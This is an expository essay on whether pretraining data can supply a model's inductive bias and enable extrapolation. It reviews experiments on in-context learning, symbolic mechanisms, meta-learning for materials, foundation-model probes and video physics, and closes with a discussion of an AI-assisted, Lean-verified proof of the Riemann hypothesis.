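Pretraining means training a model on a large, general body of data before applying it to a specific task. A model pretrained on many tasks may have learned from them what to assume about a new one. TabPFN gets most of its assumptions from synthetic tables, and CLIP's robustness to sketches comes mainly from the mix of images it trained on. Inductive bias can therefore come from data, so the boundary between the two is not fixed. A critic of the claim that inductive bias limits generalisation could argue that enough pretraining data would supply whatever assumptions a model needs, and that data would therefore matter most.

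The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule this out, because real tasks resemble one another far more than randomly chosen rules do. But the pretraining tasks cover only part of the space of possible tasks, so a new task can fall outside that part, just as a new input can fall outside the training data.

### How varied must the training tasks be?

A transformer can often learn a task from a few solved examples in its input, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested when it works on tasks unlike those in pretraining.

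Each task was a linear rule y = w·x with ten inputs. The weight vector w always had length 1, so the possible tasks form the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. A small transformer received up to 49 solved examples of a task and predicted the output for the next input. Its training tasks all came from a cap of the sphere, which contains every w within an angle φ of a fixed direction. With φ = 90°, for instance, the output never falls as the input moves in that direction, but it always falls for tasks on the far side of the sphere. With φ = 180°, the cap is the whole sphere.

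When φ was below about 120°, the transformer did well on new tasks from the cap and worse on tasks outside it. Above that, its error was similarly low for every task, including those almost directly opposite the centre of the cap. Noise in the examples raised the threshold to about 135°, but changing the number of layers or inputs did not affect it. The threshold does not correspond to a fixed share of the possible tasks, because a 120° cap contains three quarters of all directions in three dimensions and about 94% in ten.

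The variety of tasks also mattered, separately from their number. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 more models on between 4 and 2,048 distinct tasks. Models trained on few tasks failed even on new tasks from inside the cap. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow cap succeeded inside it but failed outside. Only models trained on many tasks from a wide cap succeeded everywhere.

Data can teach a model to handle tasks outside the training region, but the result also depends on inductive bias. A learner that matched the training distribution perfectly would treat every task outside the cap as impossible and fall back on the nearest task inside it. Goddard and colleagues point out that their transformers did better than this ideal learner on outside tasks because they failed to match it. The training tasks from a 130° cap do not determine what to do at 175°. Ordinary least squares, the textbook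 way to fit a linear rule, solves the tasks in any cap. On narrow caps the transformers instead learned a specialised method, which was more accurate than least squares when examples were few. On wide caps they behaved much like least squares. Variety in the training tasks seems to have made the specialised method less worthwhile, and the inductive bias of the network and its training procedure then favoured a more general one.

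Success also depends on how the new data differ from the training data. Goddard and colleagues cite earlier studies in which transformers failed when the inputs x came from a new distribution, when the relation between the examples and the answer changed, or when the new weights were orthogonal to all the training weights. They suspect that the failure on new inputs comes from too little variety in pretraining.

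### A rule or a shortcut?

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, studied a different kind of variety, the size of the vocabulary. They trained transformers from scratch on short puzzles made of arbitrary tokens. For example, with words in place of tokens, the first three words of "cat dog cat sun tree" follow the pattern ABA, so the next word should be "sun". After "cat dog dog sun tree", which starts with the pattern ABB, it should be "tree". They varied the vocabulary from 50 to 10,000 tokens and used two million training puzzles each time.

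To check whether a network had learned the pattern itself, Li and Webb computed its average internal activity at the third word for each pattern. They then swapped one average for the other and measured how often the network gave the other pattern's answer. This flip rate was 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 and close to 100% from 500 upwards. With 100 tokens, training on ten patterns instead of two raised it to 95%.

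Vocabulary size seems to affect how soon a network learns the pattern more than whether it does. Li and Webb took these measurements when each network first reached 95% accuracy. When they kept training the networks with vocabularies of 50 or 100 tokens long after that point, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. The flip rate also rose with the number of distinct puzzles. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, it was near 0% with 200 puzzles and 100% with 100,000.

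In another experiment, half of the vocabulary appeared only as A during training and the other half only as B. A network could therefore solve every training puzzle either by comparing the third word with the first two or by memorising which tokens were A tokens. At test time Li and Webb swapped the two halves, so memorising always gave the wrong answer. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while those with larger vocabularies still answered correctly.

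This is Goodman's puzzle about green and grue in a form that researchers can test by experiment. The training puzzles fit both explanations equally well, whatever the size of the vocabulary. But the shortcut requires memorising one fact per token, so there is more to learn as the vocabulary grows, while the general rule uses the same comparison for 100 tokens as for 10,000. Plausibly, the networks learn whichever solution is easier, and varied data make the general rule easier.

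The evidence on architecture is harder to reconcile with the claim. Li and Webb removed three features of the transformer one at a time, and the flip rate stayed between about 90% and 100%. They then trained a plain network without attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to relate tokens to one another. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, although it needed about twice as many training steps. They conclude that data diversity, not architecture, is the main cause. However, their networks still shared other sources of bias, such as gradient descent and a single learned representation for each token. The test puzzles also used only tokens from training, so only the combinations were new.

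### Training on extrapolation itself

If models can learn assumptions from tasks, perhaps they can learn to extrapolate by practising it. Noda, Wakiuchi and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Extrapolative Predictions of Material Properties through Learning to Learn*, tried this in materials science. At each training step they drew one target material and a small set of other materials with known properties. They chose many of these pairs so that the target lay outside the set, such as a cellulose derivative paired with a set of conventional plastics. The model then predicted the target's property as

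g(x)ᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹y

Here y holds the known properties, G the kernel values between the known materials, and g(x) the kernel values between each known material and the target. The formula is the posterior mean of a GP with an added constant term, except that a neural network transforms every material before the kernel compares them. Deep kernel learning uses the same construction but usually trains the network on the marginal likelihood, which depends only on the training points. This method instead trains the network directly on its errors on outside materials.

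In their main test, Noda and colleagues used 69,480 simulated polymers in 20 chemical classes. They trained on 19 classes and predicted specific heat or refractive index in the remaining one. Their method beat an ordinary network on most classes and was never significantly worse. They could not explain why a few classes showed no gain.

Error on the withheld class also fell as the training set grew from 950 to 38,000 polymers, none of them from that class. It fell almost steadily, at roughly the same rate for both methods. By contrast, more data on other materials made predictions worse for hydrogen compounds, perhaps because they have less in common with the rest of a materials database than polymer classes have with one another.

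For many classes, the method still performed worse than an ordinary network trained on all 20. Noda and colleagues say that it improves extrapolation without giving the model a fundamental ability to extrapolate. A smaller test on 1,345 perovskites, which withheld one combination of elements at a time, gave similar results. The table shows the root mean squared error of the predicted band gap, in eV.

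| Training | Germanium–fluorine compounds withheld | Lead–iodine compounds withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary graph network | 0.361 | 0.207 |
| Earlier method designed for extrapolation | 0.336 | 0.214 |
| Practice on extrapolation tasks | 0.301 | 0.193 |
| Ordinary network, nothing withheld | 0.244 | 0.168 |

Practice closed about half of the gap between the first and last rows in one test and about a third in the other. It also reduced the data needed for later learning. On specific heat, Noda and colleagues needed at most 500 polymers from each of two withheld classes to match a network trained on more than 1,000 of them.

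### Probing what a pretrained model assumes

A model can do very well at its pretraining task without learning the assumption its designers hoped for. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this, the inductive bias probe. A foundation model is pretrained on broad data so that people can adapt it to many tasks. The probe adapts the model to many small datasets and infers its assumptions from its predictions for inputs outside each dataset.

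Suppose a token moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1, and the model sees only the list of moves. The lists "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. Vafa and colleagues call the position the state. A model that has learned how this small world works should treat the two lists alike in any new task that depends only on position. The probe has four steps:

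1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Make a dataset of 100 move lists with the labels of their states, and fine-tune a copy of the model on it, which means continuing its training.
3. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 datasets and 100 adapted copies.
4. Compare the copies' predictions on move lists that were not in the small datasets.

There is no single right answer for a state that a small dataset misses, so the probe measures consistency instead of accuracy. It has two scores: "respecting state" is how often two inputs in the same state receive the same prediction, and "distinguishing state" is how often two inputs in different states receive different predictions. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 0 means no information and 1 is perfect. Both are necessary because a model that predicts 0 for every input respects state perfectly but distinguishes nothing.

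They applied the probe to the line and to the board game Othello, where the input is a list of moves and the state is the board. The table compares networks pretrained to predict the next move with the same networks starting from random weights. The LSTM is an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time.

| Network | Line: respects | Line: distinguishes | Othello: respects | Othello: distinguishes |
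|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, random start | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, random start | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The pretrained networks' top choice was a legal move at least 99% of the time in Othello and every time on the line. Yet in Othello, pretraining did not improve the transformer on either score. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group together boards that allow the same next moves, since the pretraining task requires nothing more. Pretrained transformers were worse at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves (0.46) than boards with different ones (0.63).

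Pretraining still helped despite the low scores. On a new task, deciding which player has more pieces on the board, the pretrained transformer was 95.6% accurate, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. Across the five types of network, those with better probe scores tended to do better on new tasks.

#### Good orbits from a bad law of gravity

In the best-known experiment in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, about 20 billion tokens. The model predicted planets' positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. A hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

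They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test they used PySR, the formula-search program from the TabularMath experiment, to find a formula for the network's predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, and none was Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

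A formula search returns a formula even when the predictions are mostly noise, so the cosines may not describe what the network computes. The failure is harder to dismiss because a very simple control method, which predicts from the two most similar known cases, recovered Newton's law in all five samples when it could compare cases by their true masses and distances. The test cases were also chosen to be close to the training cases in mass and distance. The information was therefore sufficient to recover the law, but the transformer had not learned to compare orbits by the properties that determine gravity.

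The orbits may not contain enough information to determine the forces, because the force on a planet depends on its mass, but its path around a much heavier star barely does. Vafa and colleagues partly allow for this. In the first test they scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1. In the larger test they added two known forces from each test orbit to the training data, which leaves only the distance to vary within an orbit. They also pretrained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and its force law was wrong too.

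A smaller test used three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received whole orbits and about 2% of the force values, without being told that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models exist now.

Vafa and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which a graph network did recover Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data. The designers had built Newton's laws of motion into the network's architecture.

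### Video models and physical laws

*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested whether video generators can learn physics from video alone. The team used a simulator so that they knew the physical law behind every clip. They trained diffusion models, which generate a video by removing noise step by step, on clips of balls that roll at constant speed, collide or fall. From the first three frames, each model generated the rest.

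When a rolling ball's size and speed were within the training range, scaling up from 30,000 videos and 22.5 million parameters to 3 million videos and 310 million parameters cut the error in speed from 0.022 to 0.012, close to the measurement method's own error of 0.010. Outside that range, the largest of these models still had an error of 0.427. A mid-sized model's error there was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million, so it did not fall steadily with more data.

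Kang and colleagues found that the models often copied the nearest training case. They trained one model only on slow balls (speeds of 1 to 1.25) and fast balls (3.75 to 4). When the opening frames showed a medium speed, the model generated a ball that sped up or slowed down to match one of the two groups. Narrowing the gap between the groups fixed most of these errors, and so did moving some of the training videos into the gap without increasing their total number.

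Similarity to the training data depended most on colour, then size, then speed, and least on shape, an order nobody had designed. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls in all 1,400 test cases. Colour plays no role in Newton's laws, so this is a clear case of an unhelpful inductive bias.

#### Information that the output does not use

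In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied three open video models with 1.3 to 2 billion parameters. They ran the generation process backwards from real clips, recorded the models' internal activity, and trained a simple linear classifier on it to tell plausible clips from impossible ones, such as those in which an object vanishes. On the best model the classifier was right about 81% of the time, averaged over two benchmarks. It reached only 71% on V-JEPA 2, a video model trained to predict missing content. On the compressed video that the generators take as input, it scored 50%, which is chance, so the generators must themselves compute the signal the classifier uses.

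Esmati and colleagues contrast this with evidence from earlier work, including that of Kang and colleagues, that models can produce outputs that break physical laws. Their own experiments show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to continue a scene correctly. They could also read a falling ball's starting position and speed from the model's internal activity, but both are visible in the clip. Extrapolation requires the right rule for combining such quantities, and a linear classifier cannot show whether the model has that rule.

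*PHYSWEEP* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) directly tested the outputs of three open video models by requesting particular physical settings, such as weak or strong gravity, and measuring the setting in each generated clip. The measurement method recovered the true values almost exactly on videos from a simulator. On generated videos, it could estimate the effect of the request for only 5 of 18 combinations of model and setting, and none of those five effects differed detectably from zero.

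The errors didn't look like copies of the nearest case. In one model, gravity depended mostly on the random seed that starts the generation. One seed gave about 11.4 m/s² and another about 7.1 m/s², whether the request was for 5 or 15. Khanbayov and Kurban note that their statistical power was low, that only one of the five estimates establishes that there was no effect, and that newer models exist. Still, larger models may not copy the way Kang and colleagues saw small models do on simple scenes.

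*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, also concludes that current video generators capture regularities that accompany physical behaviour but do not enforce physical laws. To add some physics, Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *PHANTOM*, attached a second branch to a pretrained generator and trained it to predict V-JEPA 2's representation of the scene alongside the video. This raised the physical-commonsense score by 50.4% on one benchmark but by only 2.6% on its successor. The added assumptions were also learned from data, since they came from another pretrained model.

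### Does new mathematics refute the claim?

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI model, Claude (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). No model could have seen this proof in training, because it did not yet exist. The limits that inductive bias places on generalisation therefore do not prevent learned models from producing new knowledge.

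The experiments on small models are not a good reason to expect current language models to fail on new tasks. The transformers studied by Goddard, by Li and Webb, and by Vafa, and the video models studied by Kang, had at most a few hundred million parameters, and each was trained from scratch on one narrow kind of synthetic data. Current language models are far larger and are trained on text about a vast range of subjects. If variety in training produces general methods, as Goddard's study and Li and Webb's suggest, these models should handle many more new tasks. The small models' failures to learn gravity or constant motion may not carry over to them.

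A result can also be new without being out-of-domain. For example, each step of a new proof can apply a familiar rule of logic or earlier result, even if nobody has put those steps in that order. Kang and colleagues tested a simple version of this using scenes with four of eight types of object, which allows 70 combinations. They held back ten combinations from training and asked people whether the generated videos looked physically wrong.

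| Combinations in training | Training videos | Unseen combinations that looked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 10% |

Even the smallest training set included every pair of object types, so the test scenes combined familiar parts. The models learned to recombine these parts, although they did not learn to handle speeds outside the training range. But they needed to train on many of the possible combinations. Training sets with more combinations also had more videos, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. It also provides little evidence about how far recombination can reach in mathematics.

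Checking lets a system correct its mistakes, which the earlier prediction tasks did not allow. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A system that wrote each line correctly 99.9% of the time would still make about 17,000 mistakes over that length, but with a checker it can find them and try again. Similarly, if a model has only a 1% chance of finding a correct argument for some step, 500 independent attempts give a 99.3% chance that at least one is correct, and the checker identifies it.

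A model that extrapolates a damped oscillator could also produce 500 different continuations, but the existing measurements wouldn't show which one is right. To find out, someone would have to measure the later motion, which means collecting data from the new region. Lean applies the same rules to new theorems as to old ones, so it can check a candidate proof of either. A model with a checker can therefore succeed even if its inductive bias doesn't make the right answer its first choice, as long as the bias gives that answer a realistic chance. If that chance is one in a trillion per attempt, a million attempts will almost certainly fail, so the bias still limits what the search can find.

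It is unclear whether the proof lay outside Claude's training domain, because there is no agreed way to draw that boundary for a model trained on a vast range of text. A certificate of correctness doesn't help, since it covers the proof and not how it was found. It is also unclear how much of the direction came from the model. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge, who describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".
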